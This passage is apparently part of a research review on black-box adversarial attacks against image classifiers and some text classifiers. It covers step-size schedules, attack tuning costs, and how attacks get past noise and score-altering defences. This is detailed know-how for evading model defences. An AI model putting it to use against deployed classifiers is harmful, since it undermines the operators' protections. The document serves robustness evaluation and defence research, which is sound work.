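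Another version adjusts the step after every trial, multiplying it by a number F after a success and dividing it by F^(1/4) after a failure. One success and four failures leave the step unchanged, so the step settles where about a fifth of trials succeed. With F = 1.5, each success lengthens the step by 50% and each failure shortens it by about 10%. The attacker needs no budget, source model or extra queries to use this rule. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) shows that this kind of feedback brings a step back into a useful range when it is much too short or too long.

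An attacker could apply the rule directly to the width of the squares. This would work well in the block example, where nine-block trials succeed 27% of the time when 40% of the blocks are wrong and 10% of the time when 30% are, because the better choice changes between those two points. But a square can't be smaller than one pixel, so the rule has no further effect at that width. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) applies the rule to discrete problems, but uses it for a different kind of setting, the number of candidates an algorithm creates per round. Yatsura and colleagues compared their controller only with the two fixed schedules, so it is unknown whether training a network does better than this rule.

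The right success rate also depends on how much information guides each trial. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD, an attack with full access to the model, follows the true gradient, so most of its steps should increase the loss. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check did so, or if the best result has stopped improving. With 100 steps, the first check comes after step 22, and later checks are closer together.

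Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 to 37 of 43 defended models, depending on the loss. It lowered average robust accuracy about 1 to 2 points further than the strongest fixed-step version did. Where it clearly lost, the best fixed step was usually the largest one tested, which suggests that the defence had made the gradient misleading. A rule that only shortens the step is a poor choice in that case.

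### Adaptive methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Square Attack widely. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), the attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of three datasets. *DIGN* (2026) uses it to test a new defence.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* treats the width and position of every square as values to optimise, so the attack needs no schedule. *Dashed Line Defense* tests a variant of Square Attack that adds a schedule for deciding which squares to keep. The attacker sometimes keeps a square that makes the loss worse, with a probability that falls as a "temperature" drops by 0.3% per step. If the attacker keeps no square for 20 consecutive steps, the temperature returns to its starting value. This variant can help an attacker get past a defence that distorts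 the scores, but it doesn't change how the squares shrink.

None of these papers compares a new size schedule with Meta Square Attack, so they don't supersede its results. The closest recent test of a learned schedule is *RLGPA* (2026), a label-only attack designed to change as few parts of an image as possible. It uses a planner trained with reinforcement learning to choose how coarse each change should be. In targeted attacks on 100 images with 2,000 queries each, the planner did significantly better than random choices, but not significantly better than a fixed schedule or the best fixed policy.

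*RLGPA* also tested the planner with some of its inputs removed. The median number of changed elements was 24.5 with all inputs, 29.0 without information about recent progress, and 30.5 without information about the phase of the attack and the remaining budget. Both kinds of information seem useful, as in Meta Square Attack, although 100 images are too few to rank them. The best of five untrained networks also reached 29.0, because its random preferences happened to resemble a good fixed policy.

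## Can settings be tuned in advance on other models, and what does that cost?

An attacker can tune fixed settings on source models and then use the best configuration unchanged on the target. Yatsura and colleagues trained the controller for Meta Square Attack in much the same way. The real attack may involve different images and a smaller query budget, as well as a different model.

DACES, a label-only attack by Duwe and colleagues, has too many settings to tune by hand, which makes it a thorough test of tuning in advance on other models.

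### How DACES works

DACES uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. In each generation, the attacker draws random changes to the image from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. *EvolBA* (2024) had already used CMA-ES in a label-only attack.

The attacker ranks each candidate image x by a value that should be as low as possible:

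F(x) = ‖x − x*‖₂ + penalty(x)

Here x* is the original image. The penalty is zero if the model misclassifies x and very large otherwise, so misclassified candidates rank first, in order of distance. The centre m of the distribution then moves:

new m = m + c · Σᵢ wᵢ · (δᵢ − m)

where δᵢ is the i-th best change, the weights wᵢ get smaller down the ranking, and c sets how far the centre moves. The attacker also updates the step size σ and a separate spread for each value. The full method tracks how every pair of values varies together, which would take more than 22 billion numbers for a 224 × 224 colour image. DACES treats the values as independent. It also searches only 768 values, a grid of 16 × 16 blocks in three colours, and enlarges each block to 14 × 14 pixels.

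The attack starts at the original image with m = 0. If σ is too small, the model classifies every candidate correctly and all of them get the same penalty. The ranking then favours the smallest changes, which pulls the search away from the boundary. To prevent this, the attacker keeps m at zero and multiplies σ by about 1.5 each generation while at least 95% of the candidates keep the correct label. On a ResNet-50, this always produced a misclassified image within three generations. Duwe and colleagues write that one misclassified candidate out of 23 ends this phase, but under the rule in their pseudocode it takes two, because 22 out of 23 is still 95.7%.

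CMA-ES normally needs a label for every candidate. DACES saves queries in three stages:

1. While the population is still far out on the misclassified side, the attacker queries only the candidate closest to the original image. If the model misclassifies it, the attacker assumes that it misclassifies the others too.
2. Once a closest candidate has come back with the correct label, the attacker queries about the closest 30% and assumes that the rest are misclassified.
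3. When at least 75% of those queried have the correct label, the attacker queries the whole population.

The attacker can return from stage 3 to stage 2, but not to stage 1. In a version with a population of 21, stage 2 covered 62% of generations and stage 1 less than 1%. The attack completed 2,575 generations in 30,000 queries. It would have completed 1,428 if it had queried every candidate.

### Tuning 16 settings at once

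The search covered 16 settings, including population size, block size and the growth of σ in the first phase. A grid search with just two values per setting would require testing 65,536 combinations. Duwe and colleagues instead used SMAC3, a program that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose promising configurations.

They combined it with Hyperband, which gives many configurations a short trial and keeps only the best for a longer one. Here, each longer trial had seven times the budget of the one before, so the attacks ran for 612, 4,285 or 30,000 queries. Some configurations skipped the short trials, in case those were misleading.

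| Group | Configurations run | Queries per attack | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, short trials | 49 | 612 | 29,988 |
| 1, survivors | 7 | 4,285 | 29,995 |
| 2, medium trials | 11 | 4,285 | 47,135 |
| 2, survivor | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 3, full trials | 3 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 71 runs of 63 configurations | | 227,118 |

Running all 63 configurations for 30,000 queries would have taken 1.89 million, so dropping the weak ones early saved 88%.

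That total is for one attack per run, but one image is not enough to judge a configuration. Duwe and colleagues used 200 images, four networks and ten random seeds. Trying every combination of these would take 8,000 attacks per configuration (their paper gives 800 by mistake). They instead gave each seed its own 20 images, which reduces the number to 800. If every run in the table covered all 800 attacks, the search took about 182 million queries. The true figure is probably lower, because they stopped testing a configuration when it failed on too many images.

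An attacker with an H100 graphics card could run the search's 182 million queries in about 42 hours, since a full DACES attack took about 25 seconds on one. On a paid service, the search would be too expensive for most attackers. It would cost about $273,000 at the $1.50 per 1,000 images that Guo and colleagues reported for Google's service in 2019.

The search cut the population size from a default of 60 to 23. This should matter most in short attacks, because 1,000 queries are enough for 43 full generations with a population of 23 but only 16 with a population of 60.

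### Were the test images new?

Duwe and colleagues tested DACES on 200 ImageNet images and seven networks. They don't describe a separate set of images for tuning, so the tuning and test images may overlap. The four networks used for tuning are probably the four undefended ones in the test.

A later check makes overfitting to particular images unlikely. On four of the networks, the attack's results for 800 more images did not differ significantly from those for the original 200, and were 0.3% better on average.

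The settings transferred to some extent to the other three ImageNet networks, which were adversarially trained and probably played no part in the tuning. DACES had the best average over the whole attack on two of them and came third on the other.

### Where the tuned attack wins and loses

The ImageNet columns in this table show each network's median L2 distance, averaged over the seven networks. "Whole attack" is the average distance over all 30,000 queries, which is the area under the curve of distance against queries, divided by 30,000.

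| Attack | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 30,000 | Whole attack | CIFAR-100, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 20.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| HopSkipJump | 22.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| CGBA | 19.7 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Triangle Attack | 8.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 42.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

On ImageNet, DACES had the best average over the whole attack. It did best on all four ResNets, two of them adversarially trained, but CGBA did better than DACES on both VGG-16 networks and on a vision transformer.

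At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack was far ahead. The attacker draws a triangle between the original image and successive misclassified images, and changes the triangle's angles to reach the boundary. With an L2 bound of 10, Triangle Attack would have succeeded on more than half the images for four of the seven networks, while DACES would have done so for none. But Triangle Attack improved little after that. By 30,000 queries, it had the smallest distance on only one of the 1,400 combinations of image and network.

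For CIFAR-100, Duwe and colleagues kept the ImageNet settings but divided the step size by ten and searched all 3,072 values of the small images. HopSkipJump was best on three of the four networks, and CGBA had the best average. After 1,000 queries on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, the median distance was 2.09 for DACES and 0.36 for HopSkipJump. By 30,000 queries, the medians were 0.12 and 0.09.

The tuning wasn't repeated on CIFAR-100, so either the settings or the method could have caused the slow start. The step size was divided by ten on a guess that these networks would be less robust, and the other settings came from a search over a quarter as many values.

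### Tuning for one budget and attacking with another

Tuning with 30,000 queries doesn't appear to have made DACES worse in short attacks, despite its result at 1,000 queries. Duwe and colleagues compared one tuned version of DACES with the same attack at its software library's default settings. The tuned version was significantly better up to about 10,000 queries, after which the two were similar. Tuning therefore helped most when queries were scarce, though not enough for DACES to match Triangle Attack.

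This may be because the search minimised the area under the whole curve, not the final distance. Progress in the first 1,000 queries counted, but those queries are only a thirtieth of the curve's length. A configuration that starts slowly can make up for it later, which doesn't help an attacker with only 1,000 queries.

In DACES, the attacker can enlarge the small grid into solid blocks or blend smoothly between neighbouring values, and the better choice depends on the query budget. When each version was tuned separately, blending gave smaller distances on all four undefended networks at 1,000 queries, while solid blocks gave smaller distances on all four at 10,000. On a ResNet-50, for example, the distances at 1,000 queries were 13.2 with blending and 16.1 with blocks. At 10,000 queries, they were 1.8 with blending and 1.6 with blocks.

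This also casts doubt on Hyperband's assumption that a short trial predicts the result of a long one. Relying on a trial of 612 queries would probably have meant wrongly choosing blending for an attack of 30,000 queries. The longer trials in groups 2 and 3 offer some protection against such mistakes, but they cover only 14 new configurations.

An attacker who expects to have 1,000 queries per attack should tune with the same number. Dropping configurations early would save few queries, because Duwe and colleagues found that a useful trial of a configuration needs at least 500. Even without early dropping, testing each of 63 configurations in 800 attacks of 1,000 queries would take about 50 million queries, less than a third of the original search. They did not run this test, so it is unknown how much closer DACES would come to Triangle Attack.

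### Tuning again for every model

DACES uses one configuration for all its ImageNet targets, whereas *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes its attack again for each model. That attack has full access to the model, including its gradients, so a black-box attacker can't use it, but the paper does show how much the best settings can vary between models.

The attack, FMN, searches for the smallest change to an image that causes a mistake. It tightens its distance limit whenever the image is misclassified and loosens it otherwise. Mura and colleagues made three parts of it interchangeable: the loss, the optimiser that turns gradients into steps, and the schedule for the step size. This gave 12 usable combinations. For each one, they ran 32 trials of 200 steps on batches of 128 images. The first eight trials used settings spread evenly over the allowed range. For the other 24, they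 used Bayesian optimisation to choose settings predicted to give a smaller median distance. They then tested the best settings on 1,000 images not used for tuning.

The top-ranked tuned configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than FMN's default configuration on all 12 defended models. Part of this extra drop came from changing the loss, so it overstates the effect of tuning the numerical settings alone.

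One combination ranked among the top three on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but its best step size ranged from 0.031 to 0.299. If a black-box attacker copied the best step size from one model, it could be almost ten times too high or too low for another. This may not matter much in practice, because 32 trials can't locate the best value precisely and several step sizes may work about equally well. Mura and colleagues did not check this by testing one model's settings on another.

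In the reported results, the tuned attack beat Auto-PGD, which needs no manual tuning, on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. That count uses whichever of the top three configurations did best on the test images. The configuration that ranked first during tuning beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on four models, tied on one and lost on four. It won on all three ImageNet models.

The time comparison also leaves out the tuning. FMN took about 5 seconds to find minimum distances for 128 images, while Auto-PGD took 18 to 20 seconds because it had to run five times with different limits. But tuning a single combination took 263 seconds. With that time included, FMN would be faster only for more than about 2,400 images, or nearly 29,000 if all 12 combinations were tuned.

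### Learning a rule from other texts

Tuning in advance can also produce a rule that picks a setting for each input. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) does this for attacks that replace words in a text with synonyms. The attacker can read the classifier's probabilities and must first find the words that influence them most.

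The simplest way to find the important words is to remove each word in turn, which takes 200 queries for a text of 200 words. Alternatively, the attacker can divide the text into N parts, remove each part in turn, and then repeat the process on the part that matters most. With N = 3, this finds a word in about 15 queries, but it can miss important words, so the attacker may have to replace more words.

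Dynamic Select sets N according to the length of the text. Belde and colleagues divided a separate set of texts into five length ranges and kept the N that needed the fewest queries in each. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, N was 3 for texts of up to 600 words, 2 for 600 to 800 words, and 6 for longer ones.

The learned rule, Dynamic Select, did not consistently improve on always using N = 3. It needed fewer queries against three of the six target models and more against the other three. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so the rule chooses N = 3 for most of them, and the highest ranges probably contain too few texts for a reliable choice. Hybrid Select, a simple fixed rule, did better than both. The attacker repeatedly divides the text into three until a part contains at most 10% of the words, then tests those words one at a time. Against DistilBERT, a small language model, Hybrid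 Select averaged 392 queries, compared with 456 for Dynamic Select. It also needed fewer queries against the other five models.

The results for news articles are harder to interpret. Dynamic Select used N = 2 at every length, so it should match the older method of dividing each text in half. But against DistilBERT, it reportedly averaged 169 queries, compared with 153 for the older method.

### Who pays for the tuning queries

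Tuning queries, like those in PSBA's shared warm-up, can be divided among the attacks that use the result. The 182 million tuning queries for DACES average about 130,000 for each of the 1,400 combinations of image and network in the ImageNet test, more than four times the attack's own query budget. An attacker who copies the published settings doesn't need to make any of these tuning queries.

A report should list queries to source models separately, because they don't count against the attack's query budget but do require computing time and suitable models and images. Suya and colleagues point out that such assumptions about what an attacker knows strongly affect which attacks are possible in practice.

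Published measures usually leave out tuning. Zheng and colleagues rate attacks by average queries, median queries and success rate. *RobustBlack* counts the model calls made during the attack phase, so a method that learns from other models beforehand can appear to need less work than one that does all its learning on the target.

Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison between attacks. Duwe and colleagues searched extensively for good DACES settings but ran the four other attacks with their published settings. This is less of a problem at 30,000 queries, where DACES did about as well without tuning. At smaller budgets, some of its lead over HopSkipJump could come from the extra tuning.

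Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of every method they tested, including a learning rate chosen from four candidates, but their query counts cover only runs with the chosen settings. An attacker who had to try all four learning rates on the target would need roughly four times as many queries.

### Default settings in short attacks

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) compared their attack with several others at a limit of 500 queries, or 300 in one case. They ran HopSkipJump with 100 samples per gradient estimate, its published starting value, and a maximum of 100 iterations. Counting the queries used by binary searches, 500 queries allow only about three iterations, so the attack never comes close to that maximum. Using 25 samples would allow about nine iterations, with noisier gradient estimates. That might work better or worse, but they report only one setting.

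On an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached an average L2 distance of 48.8, compared with 35.1 for the paper's own attack. The paper's attack beat HopSkipJump at these settings, but the comparison does not show whether it would beat a version of HopSkipJump adapted to 500 queries.

Chistyakova and Pautov's own attack trains a small stand-in model on the target's answers, attacks the stand-in with full access and tries the result on the target. The initial training uses 300 answers, which they count towards the query budget, as a fair comparison requires. They also let the rival attacks finish an iteration that went over the limit, which slightly favours the rivals.

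The comparison with Square Attack is less useful. Because that attack moves pixels straight to the distortion bound, its average distance mostly reflects the bound the tester chose. The settings list a bound of 32/255, or about 0.125, but the reported L∞ distance is 0.250 in every test. A different pixel scale could explain the factor of two. The average query count also equals the budget each time, so it doesn't show how soon the attack first succeeded.

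### Averages that leave out failures

Many papers average the distance or number of queries over successful attacks only, which favours attacks that fail on the hardest inputs.

In one test by Chistyakova and Pautov on a vision transformer, the AdvViT attack had an average L2 distance of 34.5, compared with 49.3 for their own attack. But AdvViT succeeded on 75% of the images, while their attack succeeded on all of them. If AdvViT needed an average distance above about 94 to succeed on the remaining quarter, its overall average would be worse than theirs.

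A lower query count can come with a lower success rate. Belde and colleagues combined Dynamic Select with Hybrid Select and tested the combination against GPT-2 on IMDB. It averaged 463 queries per successful attack, slightly fewer than the 475 for Hybrid Select alone, but its success rate was 69%, compared with 98% for Hybrid Select alone.

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks is most misleading when most attacks fail. When Belde and colleagues allowed only three word replacements, the method that divides the text in half succeeded on 13% of texts. It averaged 32 queries over its successes and 48 over all texts. Dividing 48 by 0.13 gives roughly 370 queries per success, which is a far more useful figure than 32 for an attacker who needs any one text to succeed.

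For distances, the tester can avoid the problem by counting each failed attack as an infinite distance and taking the median over all images. The median stays finite as long as more than half of the attacks succeed.

### What a report should state

A reader needs to know exactly what counts as a success. *Back in Black* (2021) found that papers differ on this and describes each definition by whether it requires misclassification, a limit on queries and a limit on distortion. For an attack with tuned settings, a report should also state:

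- the models and images used for tuning, and whether any of them appear in the test;
- the query budget of the trials and the quantity that the search optimised;
- the number of tuning queries, with those to the target listed separately, and the number of attacks that share them;
- the settings of every rival attack and how much tuning each one received;
- success rates over all attacked images at several budgets, including the smallest one for which the paper recommends the attack;
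- the total number of queries, including those in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

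## How do noise and defences change the best settings?

The best distance for one-sided probes grows with the square root of the error in the scores. Rounding scores to two decimals instead of four makes that error a hundred times larger, so the best distance and the bound on the slope error both grow tenfold. If the attacker kept the old distance, the bound would grow about fiftyfold.

Paired probes need a smaller adjustment, because their best distance grows with the cube root of the error. If the error grows 100-fold, the best distance grows only 4.6-fold, but the error remaining at that distance grows about 22-fold. In the earlier worked example, this reduces the advantage of pairing from a factor of 11 with four decimals to about 5 with two.

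Unlike rounding, random noise gives a different answer each time, so an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging k answers divides the noise by √k, but the slope error shrinks only with the square root of the noise, so halving the error takes 16 times as many queries. Testing new directions is usually a better use of the extra queries, because the noise also averages out across directions and each new direction adds information about the gradient.

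### Noise in the scores and noise in the input

A defender can add random noise to the model's input image or to its output scores. Noise in the scores has the same size everywhere, so it hides small differences where the score is nearly flat and matters less where the score is steep. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) tested this kind of defence and found that attacks gradually needed more queries as the noise increased. Some of the targeted NES attacks it counted as successes had turned the image completely black, so a success rate without a distance limit can make such a defence look weaker than it is.

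Noise in the input changes the score most where the score is steep, which is also where the attacker's probes change it most. The slope therefore cancels out, and the effect of the noise depends on the ratio α = ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's probes, both per pixel value. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) proved an upper bound on the queries that a one-sided gradient-estimation attack needs, which grows in proportion to (α + √2/2)².

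A simpler calculation gives a similar result. If the score is roughly linear over the length of a probe and each comparison uses two new queries, the attacker needs 1 + 2α² times as many directions to reach the same cosine with the true gradient.

| α | Directions needed, simple calculation | Upper bound on queries, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 times as many | 1.3 times as high |
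| 1 | 3 times | 5.8 times |
| 10 | 201 times | 229 times |

NES uses a probe distance of 0.001, so input noise of 0.01 gives α = 10. Its paired probes are twice as far apart, which reduces the factor from 201 to 51. Even so, 1,000 queries would be only about as useful as 20 without noise. With a probe distance of 0.01, the factor would be 1.5.

### Small input noise in 2021

In 2021, Byun and colleagues proposed adding a small amount of noise to every input, which takes one line of code. Noise of 0.01 lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ordinary images only from 76.1% to 75.5%, but it cut the average success rate of six attacks, each with 20,000 queries per image, from 87.9% to 10.0%. Noise of 0.001 barely affected accuracy and still reduced the average success rate to 29.5%.

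Byun and colleagues considered an attacker who uses longer probes, but argued that these would bring errors of their own. They instead tested an attacker who sends each HopSkipJump query several times and takes the most common label. On CIFAR-10, the results with noise of 0.01 were:

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
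| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

Repeating queries therefore helped only with budgets above about 50,000 queries. Without the defence, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images with 10,000.

Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated how well small noise protects a model because it ignored attackers who lengthen their probes. When the defence noise and the NES probe distance were both 0.01, NES almost never failed. But an attacker can't lengthen the probes indefinitely. On ImageNet, raising the probe distance from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandits from 5.0% to 25.7%. A defender can therefore add more noise than the attacker can match. To preserve accuracy, Qin and colleagues first fine-tune the model on noisy images.

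### Why noise stops some random searches

Even slight input noise affects the score more than one of SimBA's steps does. If the gradient is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changing one value by 0.2 affects the score about a nineteenth as much as noise of 0.01 on every value, and about half as much as noise of 0.001. In tests by Byun and colleagues, SimBA's success rate after 20,000 queries fell from 74.4% without noise to 50.4% with noise of 0.001 and 10.0% with noise of 0.01.

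The distances suggest that SimBA almost stopped moving when noise was added. With noise of 0.01, the average L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.57, compared with 4.02 without noise. If the step size was the standard 0.2, SimBA accepted about 8 steps with noise and about 400 without it. A likely reason is that the attacker compares each new score with the last accepted one. Noise probably helped make that accepted score low, so later trials rarely score lower.

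This could cause a rule that adjusts step size by acceptance rate to adjust it wrongly. When few trials succeed, the one-fifth rule shortens the steps, which makes the noise relatively larger. An attacker could avoid this by occasionally querying the current image again, so that one lucky score doesn't block all later trials.

Square Attack resists input noise better because each square changes many values at once. On a 32 × 32 colour image with ε = 0.05 and input noise of 0.01, a square 10 pixels wide changes the score by about 1.6 times as much as the noise typically changes the difference between two scores, compared with about 0.16 times for a single pixel. These estimates assume that gradient values have similar sizes and random signs. They suggest that the squares should shrink more slowly when the target adds noise, though Qin and colleagues found that raising the first square's share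 of the image from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

### When the labels are random

Noise causes a different problem for HopSkipJump, because a single wrong label can send its binary search to the wrong place. If 5% of labels are wrong, a search of 26 queries has a 26% chance of receiving only correct labels. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested the attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that changed some of its labels at random. The table shows the median distance from the original image to the decision boundary, divided by √d.

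| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with 3 votes per query | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump for random labels. At 5% noise, it used about a third more queries than plain HopSkipJump, but less than half as many as the version with three votes.

The attack replaces binary search with a statistical search. After each answer, the attacker updates an estimate of where the boundary lies, how gradually the labels change there, and how often labels are wrong regardless of location. The attacker next queries the point expected to reveal the most, then calculates how many probes would give as accurate a direction as HopSkipJump gets from a model without noise. The search ends when one more search query would reduce that number by less than one.

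The best probe distance depends on the kind of noise. If the model reverses a fixed share of labels everywhere, the attacker needs more probes, but making them longer doesn't help. By the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, reversing 5% of labels raises the number of probes needed by 23%. But if the defender adds noise to the input or draws the label at random from the model's probabilities, the boundary becomes a gradual transition. Very short probes on either side of its centre get each label about half the time. Within this transition, an attacker who makes the probes ten times shorter needs about 100 times as many samples.

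HopSkipJump's original probe distance, 1/d of the distance to the original image, would therefore need far too many samples. PopSkipJump uses √d/100 of that distance, which on CIFAR-10 is about 1,700 times longer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose this probe distance by testing HopSkipJump without noise and taking one of the longest distances that didn't make the results clearly worse. They tested only small images. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the same formula would make each probe almost four times as long as the distance to the original, so it may not work there.

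These results cast doubt on the repeated-query test of Byun and colleagues. HopSkipJump with repeated queries improved dramatically when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave it the longer probes, though PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. They conclude that randomised defences such as input noise and random cropping offer almost no extra protection against label-only attacks. That holds for an attacker with plenty of queries, but PopSkipJump can need a million when the noise is strong, so such noise could still stop an attacker who has only 1,000.

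### Scores altered on purpose

A defender can also change the scores systematically, rather than adding random noise, while keeping the same class on top. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), a 2022 defence, divides the possible margins into intervals, and its simplest version reverses the direction of margin changes within each interval. With intervals of length 4, a margin that really falls from 3 to 1 appears to rise from 1 to 3, so the attacker rejects a useful change.

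The defence fails if the attacker looks for higher margins instead of lower ones. A later version mixes rising and falling stretches, but *Dashed Line Defense* got past it by switching between the two goals whenever progress stalled, which reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. The paper's own defence makes the displayed margin jump between a rising and a falling branch, so that neither goal is reliable for long.

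The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues alters the model's scores to misdirect the attacker. For each query, the defender calculates how the logits respond to changes in the image. An optimiser then searches for probabilities whose margin gradient points as far as possible from the true one. It limits the total change in the probabilities to 0.5, and a final correction keeps the original top class. On ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The defence makes the model about 15% slower.

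Javeri and colleagues tested attacks with up to 1,000 queries per image. Besides Bandits and Square Attack, they used SignHunter, which estimates the sign of each gradient value, and BruSLeAttack, which changes a limited number of pixels. These are the success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Score noise | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
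| Bandits, L∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 21.0% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

Dashtbani and colleagues' random logit scaling did slightly better against L∞ Bandits, with 25.1%, but worse in the other five tests. On an ImageNet vision transformer, AAA defended better against both versions of Square Attack and against SignHunter.

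With the defence, the L∞ Square Attacks that still succeeded took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without it. Most probably succeeded with the initial stripes or the first few squares, before the defence's false scores could mislead the search much, so the later schedule would hardly matter for these images.

This protection gives users of the model less accurate probabilities. On ImageNet, the defence changed them by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

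### Why a consistent bias does not average away

Suppose a change to the image lowers the true margin from 0.60 to 0.58. If the defender adds random noise of 0.10 to each margin, comparing one query of each image correctly shows a drop only about 56% of the time. Averaging 200 queries per image raises this to about 98%. But if the defence always returns 0.60 for the original image and 0.63 for the changed one, the attacker will reject the change however many times they repeat the queries.

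Random noise in a warm-up makes the choice between settings more random, but more queries can correct this. A consistent bias can favour the same wrong setting every time, so a longer warm-up only makes the attacker more confident in it. A defence that guarantees only the top label makes entropy, the margin and the runner-up class unreliable.

Javeri and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a random search makes a wrong decision. For very short steps, this limit is the angle between the true and displayed gradients divided by 180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, so at least about 15% of decisions would be wrong. AAA's average angle soon settled at 8° to 10°. On ImageNet, many angles were near 50°, which raises the limit to about 28%. The guarantee weakens as steps get longer, so longer steps might help an attacker, but the paper doesn't test this.

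These angles seem too small to explain such a large drop in success. A short step in a direction 50° from the true gradient still makes 64% as much progress as one along it. Perhaps success drops because the defence solves a new optimisation problem for every image, which may make the displayed margin jump between neighbouring images in ways the angle doesn't measure. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish the cause.

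On the vision transformer, two adapted versions of Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images against Gradient Confusion. The first averages ten answers per image, and the second reverses its goal when progress stalls. The better of the two reached 36.2% against random logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA.

This is weak evidence of resistance to adapted attacks. Ordinary L∞ Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion on the same model. Javeri and colleagues don't state the norm for the adapted tests, but if it was also L∞, both adaptations made the attack worse. Averaging was bound to make it worse, because the defence always returns the same answer to the same image, so sending each query ten times reduces a budget of 1,000 queries to 100 useful answers.

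A more relevant test would use only the labels. *Dashed Line Defense* notes that its method has no effect on label-only attacks because it never changes the predicted class, and the same is true of Gradient Confusion. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the label-only attack RayS succeeded on 67.6% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries, at a tighter bound of 0.03. The classifiers differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an attacker facing altered scores may do better by ignoring them. Ignoring scores wouldn't solve the problem of input noise, which affects labels too.

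Other defences look for suspicious series of queries, and adapted attacks have weakened some of them.

### How the defender trained the model

A model's training settings also affect how easy it is to attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) tested models trained with different settings against two attacks, both with an L∞ bound of 8/255. The first was a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares an adversarial example on other models (ten in this study) and tries it on the target. The second was Square Attack with 500 queries.

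The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, had opposite effects on the two attacks:

| Dataset | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
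| ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 65% | 14% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |

Zimmer and Karame attribute this to smoothness. A higher learning rate tends to produce a model whose loss has less curvature with respect to the image. An attacker then needs a larger change to the image to fool the model, which makes query attacks harder. But the model's gradients also resemble those of ordinary source models more closely, so adversarial examples made on those models transfer to it more easily.

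Lower clean accuracy explains part of the difference under Square Attack, but probably not all of it. Of the images it classified correctly without the attack, the ImageNet model still classified about 26% correctly under attack at a learning rate of 0.001 and 49% at 0.1.

Smoothness also affects the best probe distance. If the score curves four times as strongly, one-sided probes should be half as long. Probes tuned on smooth source models may therefore be too long for a target trained with a low learning rate. Zimmer and Karame did not test this, since Square Attack has no probe distance.

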